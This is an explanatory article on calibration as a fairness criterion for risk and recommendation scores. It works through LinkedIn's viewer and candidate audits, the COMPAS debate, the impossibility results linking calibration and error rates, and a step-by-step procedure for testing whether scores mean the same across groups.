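# Calibration as a fairness condition for scoring models: from the candidates who are scored to the users who are served

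## Scores, outcomes, and the two sides of a recommendation

Calibration is a property of probabilistic predictions. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Lenders, courts, hospitals and websites now use statistical models that assign probabilities to people, and for about ten years researchers have debated what would make these probabilities fair to women and men, or to different ethnic groups. One leading answer is calibration within each group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, reports that calibration still has the strongest claim among the proposed statistical conditions to being a real requirement of fairness, though she criticizes the usual argument for it.

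### Calibration with and without groups

Suppose a professional networking site notifies its members of new jobs. For each pairing of a member and a job, a model produces a *score*, which here is its estimate of the probability that the member will apply if notified. The *outcome* is 1 if the notified member applies and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the site sent 900 notifications last month, each to a different member, and that the model gives only three different scores, which keeps the table short.

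| Score | Members notified | Members who applied | Share who applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 80% |

This score is calibrated because in every row the share who applied equals the score. If $S$ is the score and $Y$ is the outcome, calibration means that $P(Y=1 \mid S=s)=s$ for every value $s$ the model gives.

Calibration is a weaker demand than it may look. Of the 900 members, 300 applied, so a model that gave everyone a score of one third would be calibrated too, but nobody could use it to decide whom to notify. A model can also be calibrated for a whole population but badly miscalibrated for groups within it. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) gives the case of 100 released prisoners with a score of 0.8 for reoffending, of whom 80 reoffend. If 81 of them are men, and all but one of the men reoffend,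 the rate at this score is about 99% for the men and zero for the other 19 people.

*Calibration within groups* rules this out by requiring the equality to hold in each group $g$ separately: $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g)=s$. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, treat this as a fairness condition because, if it fails at some score, people with that score can have different average prospects depending on their group. Whoever decides about them then has a clear incentive to treat them differently because of their group.

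Strictly, that argument supports something a little weaker. The decision-maker has this incentive only if the groups differ from each other at the same score. If 20% of the men and 20% of the women with a score of 0.4 apply, the number is wrong, but it is wrong in the same way for everybody. *Between-group calibration* is the condition that cases with the same score have the same average outcome in every group, whether or not that average equals the score. Here is a second model that meets it:

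| Score | Men notified | Men who applied | Women notified | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| 0.4 | 150 | 30 (20%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| 0.8 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |

The rates for men and women match in each row, so between-group calibration holds. Calibration within groups fails in all three rows because the model overestimates the rate for both groups. Replacing 0.2 with 0.1, 0.4 with 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.6 makes the score meet this stronger condition without using anyone's gender. The same conversion table can be used for all groups whenever their rates match at each score.

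The weaker condition has a loophole. In *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2022) imagine a lender whose model always scores men's risk of default below one half and women's at one half or above. No man has the same score as a woman, so there is nothing to compare, and between-group calibration holds whatever the actual default rates. They therefore add a second clause, under which no person in one group may have a higher score but a lower expected outcome than a person in the other. Calibration within groups doesn't need this clause, because it ties each group's scores to that group's own outcomes.

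The terminology is inconsistent. Between-group calibration is also called "sufficiency" and "predictive parity", and Hu treats it as a weaker form of calibration within groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses "miscalibration within groups" for the difference *between* groups at the same score. Checking whether the formula ends in "$= s$" is a safer way to tell the two conditions apart than relying on their names.

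Both conditions cover only the groups that someone has chosen to check. Everyone belongs to many groups, and Hu points out that any imperfect model is miscalibrated for at least one group, because the people it got wrong can themselves be defined as a group. One technical response is multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration in every group of a large collection, where the groups may overlap.

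### Viewers and candidates

So far the site has had to be fair to only one kind of person, but a recommendation usually involves two parties. In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), who audited algorithms at LinkedIn, call the person who sees the recommendations the *viewer* and whatever the site recommends the *candidate*. Suppose Dana opens a page of people she may know, and Omar is third on it. Dana is the viewer and Omar is a candidate. When Omar opens his own page, he is the viewer and Dana may be a candidate. On Dana's page of jobs, she is again the viewer, and the candidates are vacancies, which have no gender or race, though the employers have interests too.

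The site fully controls whether Omar appears on Dana's page, and how high. Yu and Saint-Jacques call this the *opportunity* and distinguish it from the outcome, a connection, which depends on what Dana and Omar choose to do. They take LinkedIn's aim to be equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates. "Better qualified" here means only that a candidate tends to produce more of whatever outcome the algorithm predicts.

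Sometimes one person fits both roles. InstaJob, LinkedIn's real counterpart to the notifications above, tells some members early about a new vacancy. The member decides whether to apply, as a viewer would. Yet Yu and Saint-Jacques treat the members as candidates in their audit, because the algorithm gives early notice only to those whose scores clear a threshold. The outcome also has three possible values instead of two. It is 1 if the member applies and attracts a recruiter's attention, a fixed fraction if the member applies but does not, and 0 if the member does not apply. The score is therefore an expected value rather than a probability, and calibration means that the average outcome at each score equals the score.

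Every recommendation involves a viewer and a candidate, so "calibrated within groups" is incomplete unless it specifies whose group is meant. Suppose the site shows 400 recommendations on the people page, all with a score of 0.2. Half go to women and half to men, and each half contains equal numbers of female and male candidates. If 30% of the recommendations shown to women and 10% of those shown to men lead to a connection, regardless of the candidate's gender, the connection rate is 20% for both female and male candidates. This matches the score, so an auditor who checked only the candidates would miss that the score is too low for female viewers and too high for male viewers.

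### Retrieval, scoring and serving

Dana's page starts from far more candidates than a large model could score while she waits. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that Meta, LinkedIn, Spotify and other large platforms use in some variant. The first step, *retrieval*, uses a fast, rough method to cut millions of items to hundreds or thousands. A separate model for each outcome, such as a view, a click or an application, then scores the remaining items. In the last step, *serving*, the site multiplies each predicted outcome by a *preference weight*, adds up the results and shows the items with the highest totals.

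*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's current search for jobs and people retrieves 1,000 documents from as many as 1.3 billion, and that a small language model rescores the top 250. At busy times it rescores an average of only 130, so whether it scores an item can depend on when the search is made. For a job, the model predicts relevance and five actions, including clicking, applying and dismissing. For a person, the actions include connecting, following and messaging.

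The raw scores cannot yet be used as probabilities because training methods and the sampling of training data distort them. In people search, one deliberate change to the training made the predicted scores for rare actions five times higher on average without affecting the ranking metrics. LinkedIn therefore adds a calibration layer, which learns from observed outcomes how to convert raw scores into probabilities. It produces one overall probability and a further set for each of 25 positions on the page, since the same item attracts fewer clicks lower down.

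Newer systems use a generative model that produces recommendations directly, and some replace the whole sequence of retrieval and ranking with it. But *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that the usual arrangement is still to use the generative model for retrieval and let a ranker choose. Even OneRec, which pioneered the all-in-one approach, did better with a second model choosing. In a live test, showing OneRec's own top results only matched the older system, with time spent in the app rising by 0.01%. When a second model chose among OneRec's 512 candidates, time spent rose by 0.54%.

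To rank jobs for a user, the site multiplies each job's scores by fixed weights and adds the results. Twitter published the same arithmetic for its feed, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains it. Say the site gives a click a weight of 1 and an application a weight of 5. For Dana, job A has a click score of 0.30 and an application score of 0.02, and job B has scores of 0.10 and 0.08. Job A totals 0.40 and job B 0.50, so the site shows B first.

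Suppose the click model overestimates by a factor of two, for every viewer and every job. Job A rises to 0.70 and job B only to 0.60, so their order flips. The click scores would still pass a test of between-group calibration, because the error is the same for everyone. Doubling every score wouldn't change the order of a list ranked on one outcome, but a site that adds different outcomes together needs an accurate estimate of each.

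Some recommender systems also adjust the list after ranking to produce "calibrated recommendations", a term that Harald Steck coined in 2018 and that is easily confused with score calibration. The adjusted list mirrors the mix of a user's past tastes, so someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get about 70% romances and 30% action films. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveys 53 papers on the idea, most of which reorder a finished ranking to bring the proportions into line. A list can match a user's tastes even if a score of 0.7 doesn't come true 70% of the time, and ranking by perfectly calibrated scores can still produce a list made up entirely of romances.

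### LinkedIn's two standards

LinkedIn's fairness framework, *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), has a default standard for each side of a recommendation. The standard is between-group calibration where an algorithm allocates a scarce opportunity among candidates, and a minimum quality of service for viewers.

The split makes sense because only the candidates compete with each other. Only one person can be first on Dana's page, so overestimating one candidate takes a place from another. A good page for Dana doesn't make Omar's page worse. She instead has reason to complain if her page works badly for people like her.

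The two standards also measure different things, so a site can meet either one and fail the other. Audits of quality of service, which Hsu and colleagues cite from Twitter, Microsoft and LinkedIn, compare ranking performance across groups of viewers. A common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen item the viewer acted on has a higher score than a randomly chosen item she didn't act on. Halving every score shown to women would leave their AUC unchanged, but the scores would no longer be calibrated for them. Giving every item the same average score can preserve calibration, but it lowers the AUC to one half, which is no better than chance.

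It is therefore surprising that, a year after the framework, Hsu and colleagues, most of them affiliated with LinkedIn, applied calibration to viewers. They note that the fairness literature typically defines it for candidates, and then write that "the same takeaways hold for the viewer-side case that we analyze". They support this with one lemma, about when serving by calibrated scores is best for the viewer. Kleinberg and colleagues had already applied their condition to the users of an advertising system in 2016, asking that predicted click probabilities mean the same in aggregate for men and women. But their argument for the condition concerned a decision-maker who holds two people's scores and might treat them differently, whereas here Dana makes the decision herself when she looks at her page. The question is whether calibration, which was devised for the people a model scores, still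 works as a fairness condition for the people a site serves.

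## Deciding whether calibration is the right test for the people scored

Defenders of calibration have mostly had in mind the judges, lenders and employers who must act on other people's scores. These defenders want a score to mean the same for everyone, so that a judge can interpret a risk score of 7 without considering the defendant's race. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) add in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that without calibration it is unclear how a score can measure risk at all.

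### One threshold for everyone

A judge who knows a defendant's risk must still decide how much risk to accept. Suppose detaining a defendant before trial does harm $c$ and preventing a crime has benefit $b$. Detaining someone who would commit a crime with probability $r$ has an expected benefit of $rb$, so it is worthwhile when $rb > c$, or $r > c/b$. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of a detention, the threshold is 50%.

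This formula does not include race or gender. If the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the threshold is too, and a judge who detains one person at 40% risk and releases another at 60% is holding them to different standards. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to all. In their view, fairness comes from the common threshold. Accurate scores will usually be calibrated too, but Corbett-Davies and Goel call this "largely incidental".

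*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives calibration a more central place. Suppose 80% of white defendants with a score of 8 would be arrested again if released, but only 60% of black defendants with that score. A judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8 or above. Among those detained with an 8, 40 of every 100 black defendants would not have been arrested again, compared with 20 of every 100 white defendants. The effect is the same as if she had calibrated scores and detained black defendants at 6 or above and white defendants at 8 or above, which hardly anyone would defend.

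The argument assumes that a mistake does equal harm in both groups. Long thinks that detention may well do more damage to black defendants and their communities, in which case different thresholds could be justified. The judge would still want calibrated scores, because she can't apply any threshold properly without knowing the risk.

### ProPublica's objection

Long's example uses the scale of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to be rearrested. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica audited COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, and called it biased against black defendants. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as "high risk". In the figures Long reproduces, 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested had a high-risk score (44.9%), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who were not rearrested (23.5%). Among defendants who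 were rearrested, the opposite error was more common for white defendants, 47.7% of whom had a low-risk score, compared with 28.0% of black defendants.

The makers of COMPAS replied that any given score corresponded to roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races, which is between-group calibration. ProPublica's own error rates are consistent with this. Combined with overall rearrest rates of 51% for black and 39% for white defendants, they imply that about 63% of the black and 59% of the white defendants labelled high risk were rearrested.

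Error-rate parity is appealing because it compares people who behaved alike, as ProPublica did. Two people who stay out of trouble seem to deserve the same chance of release. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues, in Loi and Heitz's summary, that calibration mainly concerns what to believe about people, whereas error rates bear on how to treat them. A decision rule has to balance two mistakes, detaining harmless people and releasing dangerous ones. If it balances them differently for each group, it may be treating the wrongful detention of one group's members as less serious.

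Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the two error rates. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants and half the false negative rate for white defendants. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that she treats a difference like this between groups as possible evidence of unfairness, not as a violation in itself.

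### Why the two conditions conflict

COMPAS could not easily have satisfied both sides. To see why, suppose that a court labels some of $N$ defendants high risk, and that a share $p$ of the $N$, called the *base rate*, will reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who are labeled high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who are not. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of those labeled high risk who reoffend. If the label is the only score defendants have, calibration for those labeled high risk means equal PPV across groups.

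The court correctly labels $Np(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ people high risk. They make up a share PPV of everyone with the label, so the number of people with the label who won't reoffend is $Np(1-\mathrm{FNR})(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$. Dividing by the $N(1-p)$ people who won't reoffend gives

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\times(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups, the only thing left to vary is the base rate. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, two groups of 1,000 people look like this:

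| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

The court could lower the FPR from 0.20 to 0.05 and keep the PPV at 0.8, but by the formula the FNR in that group would then have to be 0.8, which means missing 400 of the 500 people who will reoffend. In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova published the general result that PPV, FPR and FNR cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ, except in trivial cases such as perfect prediction.

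Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for scores. They considered calibration within groups and two forms of "balance", which require that people who will reoffend have the same average score in every group, and that people who won't reoffend do too. In a group with calibrated scores, the average score equals the base rate $p$. If $x$ is the average score of those who won't reoffend and $y$ the average score of those who will, then $(1-p)x+py=p$, which rearranges to $p/(1-p)=x/(1-y)$. Groups with the same $x$ and $y$ must therefore have the same $p$, unless $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction.

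Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

Some researchers have looked for a compromise between calibration and equal error rates. *Fairness and Calibration*, by Geoff Pleiss and colleagues, found that scores can be calibrated within groups while one error rate is equal across them. But the method essentially requires randomizing some of the predictions, which *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) calls "intuitively disturbing". Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, instead weaken calibration. Every calibrated score meets their condition, Spanning, which is compatible with error-rate parity even when base rates differ. Someone who wants both full calibration and full error-rate parity still has to give one up.

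### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Long would give up error-rate parity, and argues for this with an example about grading. A teacher marks papers from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them by mistake, so 80% of her Bs are correct in each section. But she marks down 10% of the papers that deserve an A in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in section 2 (4 of 10).

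Filbert, who wrote one of those four papers, complains that students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where the teacher would have marked his paper the same way. Long argues that unequal error rates give students no grounds to complain about how the teacher treated their section if they give nobody a reason to prefer the other one.

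This seems right about Filbert, but it leaves open why the rates differ. If the teacher applies one rubric to everyone, she can mark down 40% of the A papers in section 2 and 10% in the other section only if section 2's A papers look more like B papers. That may be chance in a classroom, but in Broward County it means that the black defendants who would not be rearrested had records more like those of defendants who would. If that is because the police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, these defendants have a serious complaint, but it is about the evidence, and a different threshold would not correct it.

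Equalizing false positive rates can also have perverse results. Long imagines a program that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants there, so some would miss out on money that white defendants with the same risk received. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if prosecutors began charging many more low-risk black people with minor drug offences and releasing them before trial, the false positive rate for black defendants would fall, because the number wrongly flagged as high risk would stay the same while the number who don't reoffend grew.

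The same authors tried lowering the rate for black defendants in the Broward data by making the predictions worse, merging low-risk and high-risk defendants and giving them all their average score. By the time the rate matched the one for white defendants, the predictions for black defendants had an AUC of 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A court using those predictions would have chosen which black defendants to detain almost at random, rather than by how dangerous they were.

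Using different thresholds is less wasteful, but it also has a drawback. Suppose the best threshold for everyone is a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that equal false positive rates would require thresholds of 17% for one race and 31% for the other. Their text gives 17% as the threshold for black defendants, but it must be the one for white defendants, given their discussion and the direction of the gap. The standard would then be too strict for white defendants and too lenient for black defendants, which would put black communities, where many of the victims live, at greater risk.

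### People, coins and rooms

Hedden considers eleven statistical conditions, including equal false positive rates, that researchers have proposed as requirements of fairness. To show that fairness does not require a condition, he needs only one case in which the predictions are perfectly fair but the condition fails.

In Hedden's example, each person is randomly given a coin and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true probability of landing heads. An algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads, using the probability on the label as the person's score and predicting heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm ignores the rooms and relies on the one relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that it isn't unfair to anyone on the basis of their room.

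Now suppose that each room has 20 people, and that the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |
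| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score if the coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score if it lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

These gaps arise because the coins in room A are mostly easy to predict and those in room B are close calls. The impossibility theorems don't explain the gaps, since the base rates are equal. Of the eleven conditions, only calibration within groups holds, because 75% of the coins labelled 0.75 land heads, and likewise for the other labels.

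Chouldechova calls equality in the row for correct predictions of heads "predictive parity", and it fails here even though every score is calibrated. An auditor who has only the yes-or-no predictions could therefore report a disparity that the underlying scores don't have.

Calibration survives in Hedden's case because each score is the coin's true probability by construction, so putting people in different rooms could make the scores miscalibrated only by chance. The case shows that calibration is compatible with perfect fairness, but not that fairness requires it. To support that requirement, Hedden relies on the argument that a score should mean the same for everyone, which he grants may support only between-group calibration.

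He also describes a version in which calibration conflicts with the principle that scores shouldn't depend on group membership. The coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in room A and 0.3 for everyone in room B. If he had to give up one, Hedden would rather give up the principle against using group membership than calibration.

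Courts have faced this choice. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that fewer than 50% of women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men. Its Supreme Court approved this in 2016 because separate tools make the scores more accurate, but it did not rule on whether they violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

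*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects that Hedden's coins are too unlike people. One can learn a coin's bias by throwing it a thousand times, but nobody can release the same defendant that often, so the developers of COMPAS had to use the records of thousands of other defendants. The paper compares two car insurers. One sets a customer's premium from her own driving, and the other from the accidents of people who resemble her in age and gender. The second insurer may charge her for what other people did.

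Many philosophers believe that people have a right to be treated as individuals, although stronger reasons can override it. For example, a doctor in an emergency may rely on group statistics to save a patient. Viganò and colleagues infer that predictions drawn from other people's data need a justification that the predictions in Hedden's coin example don't. Predictions of the first kind may be acceptable only if the harm of wrong predictions falls proportionately on different groups, which may mean error-rate parity. Viganò and colleagues claim only that the coin example can't rule this out.

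Hedden partly answers this by also imagining an algorithm that predicts loan defaults or crimes from any features and gives everyone the right probability. If those people were assigned to two rooms at random, the error rates could again differ, and it would still be odd to say that anyone had been treated unfairly because of their room. So the argument works without coins, but it still relies on groups that are as arbitrary as the rooms. Hedden says that race and gender, unlike rooms, have been grounds for oppression and influence both how people behave and what the data contain about them. His argument shows that unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves, but in a real case they can still be a reason to investigate.

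### What a score means for one person

The argument that calibrated scores mean the same for everyone is weak because each person belongs to several groups, and the same score can correspond to different outcome rates in those groups. Hu illustrates this with Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 from an algorithm that is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Among people with a score of 8, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20.

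Emily's score of 8 is hard to interpret because each of her groups has its own rate, and it isn't clear which one applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race solves it only if race is the right group for judging every individual, which nobody has shown. Hu argues that a judge who did know the right group for each defendant could look up its rate and would no longer need the assurance that calibration was supposed to give.

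A claim about groups can still be true. In Long's example, the judge needlessly detains 40 of every 100 black defendants with an 8 and 20 of every 100 white defendants, whatever the right probability is for any one of them. Hu thinks such averages are "cold comfort" to the individual, but she accepts that her objection may not persuade people who care about fairness to groups. The group claim is a reasonable basis for an audit, provided the auditor doesn't present the result as a guarantee to Emily.

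The philosopher Benjamin Eva doubts that even groups are entitled to calibration at every score. In an example that Hu discusses, drivers with a score of 1/20 have a true risk of 3/80 if they are young and 1/40 if they are old, so the score overstates the risk of old drivers more. Drivers with a score of 1/10 face the opposite error, and Eva concludes that the algorithm favours neither age group overall. He prefers to require that differences between groups' average scores match differences between their base rates. Hu replies that a careful old driver whose score is too high gains nothing when a riskier old driver's score is too low.

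*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* gives a simpler argument against requiring calibration. When people do the hiring, we don't treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If that is right, adjusting scores afterwards to offset unequal false positive rates is at least open for discussion. Loi and Heitz take an intermediate position, that miscalibration is discriminatory only in decisions where it leaves one group worse off.

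Companies also disagree. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* describes its preference for between-group calibration as consistent with Microsoft's standard. It reports that Meta checks something similar near the point where a score changes the decision, while Google tries to close gaps in false positive rates. Of the two conditions, calibration has the stronger case as a default test of scores, though a score that passes can still do a great deal of harm. Calibration corresponds to something a decision-maker needs to know and, unlike false positive rates, it can't be improved by making worse predictions or arresting more harmless people.

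### A calibrated way to refuse good borrowers

Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to black people. Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, but more black applicants live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. The bank scores everyone by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. In the invented numbers below, the bank has 1,000 applicants of each race and lends to anyone with a default risk of 20% or less.

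| Applicants | True default rate | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10% | 200 | 800 |
| South, steady income | 10% | 480 | 120 |
| South, no steady income | 60% | 320 | 80 |

In the South as a whole, 30% of black applicants and 30% of white applicants default, so scores of 0.1 for the North and 0.3 for the South are calibrated within both races. With these scores, the bank approves 200 black and 800 white applicants. If it also took income into account, its scores would be 0.1 and 0.6, and it would approve 680 black and 920 white applicants. Both policies pass a test of calibration by race, although the first turns away 480 black applicants who are as likely to repay as applicants in the North.

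The example resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. The bank loses money by doing this, which suggests that something other than risk is guiding its choice. But Corbett-Davies and Goel note that an inexperienced developer could get the same result without malice, by leaving out a useful predictor. Checking calibration among southern applicants with steady incomes would expose the problem, since they have a score of 0.3 and a default rate of 10%, but someone would first have to think of them as a group.

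The trick also works in the other direction. If white defendants' average score is below the threshold for detention, a court could give that score to all of them. It would then release them all, including the dangerous ones, and the scores would still be calibrated.

### What the outcome records

All these tests compare the score with a recorded outcome, which may not be the outcome that matters. COMPAS is supposed to measure the risk of reoffending, but its developers can observe only rearrest. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, and that the police rearrest 30 of the 40 in the first group and 20 of the 40 in the second. Scoring everyone in the first group 0.3 and everyone in the second 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated for rearrest, but it would make the first group look 50% more dangerous even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. A calibration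 test that uses arrest records can't reveal this, because the records contain the same bias as the score.

Corbett-Davies and Goel consider biased outcomes perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. Sometimes a model can predict a better outcome, such as arrests for violent crime instead of drug arrests. Black people who commit drug offences are more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same offences, but the racial mix of people arrested for violent crime is consistent with victims' reports of who the offenders were. The problem is smaller in lending, because a missed payment is the event the bank wants to predict. Biased inputs are easier to deal with than biased outcomes. If past drug arrests exaggerate the risk of black defendants but the outcome is accurate, a model that uses race as an input can learn to give those arrests less weight.

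Recommendations on a job site have the same problem. If a candidate's outcome depends on whether a recruiter responds, and recruiters overlook women, a calibrated score will correctly predict that women get fewer responses. A site that ranks by this score will place women lower and pass on the recruiters' prejudice.

Calibrated scores can be accurate and still reflect past injustice. In an example from LinkedIn's framework, a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women because only 20% of the qualified people are women. Calibrated scores will preserve that proportion. LinkedIn acknowledges that choosing calibration may merely "maintain the status quo" and could even harm underrepresented groups, but says it made the choice consciously. It argues that the model should treat people equally, while other parts of the product work towards more equal results. The product could, for instance,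 tell the recruiter that women are underrepresented in her search, or rearrange the results so that every page reflects the mix of qualified candidates.

Hedden defends the same division of labour with an analogy. If a congestion charge is hard on poor drivers, a city can keep the charge and lower their taxes, instead of expecting one policy to solve both problems. He admits that this works only if someone can and will lower the taxes. A company that sells risk scores to courts can't reform policing, and in such cases he thinks there may be good reason to change or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself.

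### Questions to answer before adopting the condition

- Will anyone use the score as a probability? A lender who derives a threshold from costs, or a site that adds several predicted outcomes together, needs calibration within groups. For ranking candidates by a single score, between-group calibration can be enough, as long as higher scores do go with better outcomes.
- What does the recorded outcome leave out? A court never observes what the people it detained would have done, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the police, recruiters or anyone else record the outcome differently for different groups, finding a better outcome comes before testing calibration.
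- Do mistakes cost everyone the same? Detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children. Corbett-Davies and Goel would keep the risk estimate as accurate as possible and set a different threshold, so that the policy choice is visible to anyone who reviews it.
- What information does the score ignore, and who would benefit if it were used? This is the question that catches the neighbourhood lender. It requires a comparison with a better-informed model.
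- Which groups does the condition cover? An audit by race and age would have found nothing wrong with Emily's score.
- Is it lawful and acceptable to use group membership in a correction? LinkedIn first looks for the cause of a gap and tries remedies that don't need demographic data, such as better training data or new predictors. It uses demographic data only as a last resort, after testing for side effects.
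- Who will deal with the inequalities that accurate scores reproduce? LinkedIn assigns them to the teams that design its products. If an organization has no one with that job, adopting calibration means accepting the 80 men and 20 women.

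## Testing whether scores mean the same for different groups

To find out whether a score of 0.4 means the same for women as for men, an auditor needs each case's score, group and outcome. Yu and Saint-Jacques used these data to audit two of LinkedIn's algorithms. Their procedure works for any model whose scores are comparable across cases.

1. Fix the outcome. It has to be the one the model predicts. If a model predicts whether two members will connect and then exchange messages, an auditor who counts only connections may find a gap even though the predictions are correct.
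2. Sort the cases by score and divide them into ten bins of equal size.
3. Compare the groups' average outcomes in each bin.
4. Within each bin, fit the regression

$$Y_i=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{Male}_i+\gamma\,\mathrm{Score}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\beta$ estimates how much better men do than women with the same score. Yu and Saint-Jacques add a term for members whose gender LinkedIn doesn't know.

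The fourth step is needed because people in the same bin can have different scores. Suppose a bin runs from 0.3 to 0.4, and the women in it score about 0.32 and the men about 0.38. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, about 32% of the women and 38% of the men will have the outcome, so the third step will show a gap of six percentage points. The regression adjusts for each person's score, so $\beta$ stays near zero.

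Ten bins give ten estimates of $\beta$, and one of them may look significant by chance. DiCiccio and colleagues suggest a standard correction, which for ten tests at the 5% level means calling a result significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. They also prefer a smooth curve to bins. The curve estimates the average outcome at each score from nearby cases, giving more weight to the closest.

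Repeat users are a bigger problem, because one person may account for hundreds of cases. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups with 50,000 cases each, in which group 1 had worse outcomes than group 2 at the same score. They then added ten people to group 1, each with 1,000 cases and unusually good outcomes. When they treated all the cases as independent, group 1 appeared to have better outcomes than group 2 at most scores. When they gave each person the same total weight, the original pattern returned.

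A site that ranks by a weighted total of several predictions should test the total as well as each prediction. DiCiccio and colleagues point out that the total can be miscalibrated even when each prediction is calibrated.

### Why averages over everyone selected mislead

The procedure derives from a test of discrimination that the economist Gary Becker introduced in 1957. Hiring more men than women doesn't by itself show that an employer is biased, since the men may have been better qualified in ways that the employer could see and an auditor can't. Becker's *outcome test* avoids this problem by comparing how the people hired perform in the job. If the employer holds women to a higher standard when hiring, the weakest women it hires will outperform the weakest men.

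Comparing all the women hired with all the men hired instead can be misleading. Yu and Saint-Jacques illustrate this with an employer who hires everyone whose chance of doing well in the job is at least 0.6, regardless of group.

| Chance of doing well | Hired from group O | Hired from group X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The same hiring rule produces different averages because group X has a larger share of strong candidates. If the twelve people from group X had instead been three at 0.6, four at 0.8 and five at 1.0, their average would have been 0.83 under the same rule. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*, because the averages include people who were far from the margin. The marginal outcome, the average for those who only just got the job, is 0.6 in both groups and correctly shows that both groups faced the same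 standard.

Averages can also hide real bias. Suppose the employer requires 0.8 from group O but only 0.6 from group X, and hires six people from group O, five at 0.8 and one at 1.0. These six average 0.83, the same as the stronger version of group X, so comparing averages would not reveal the bias.

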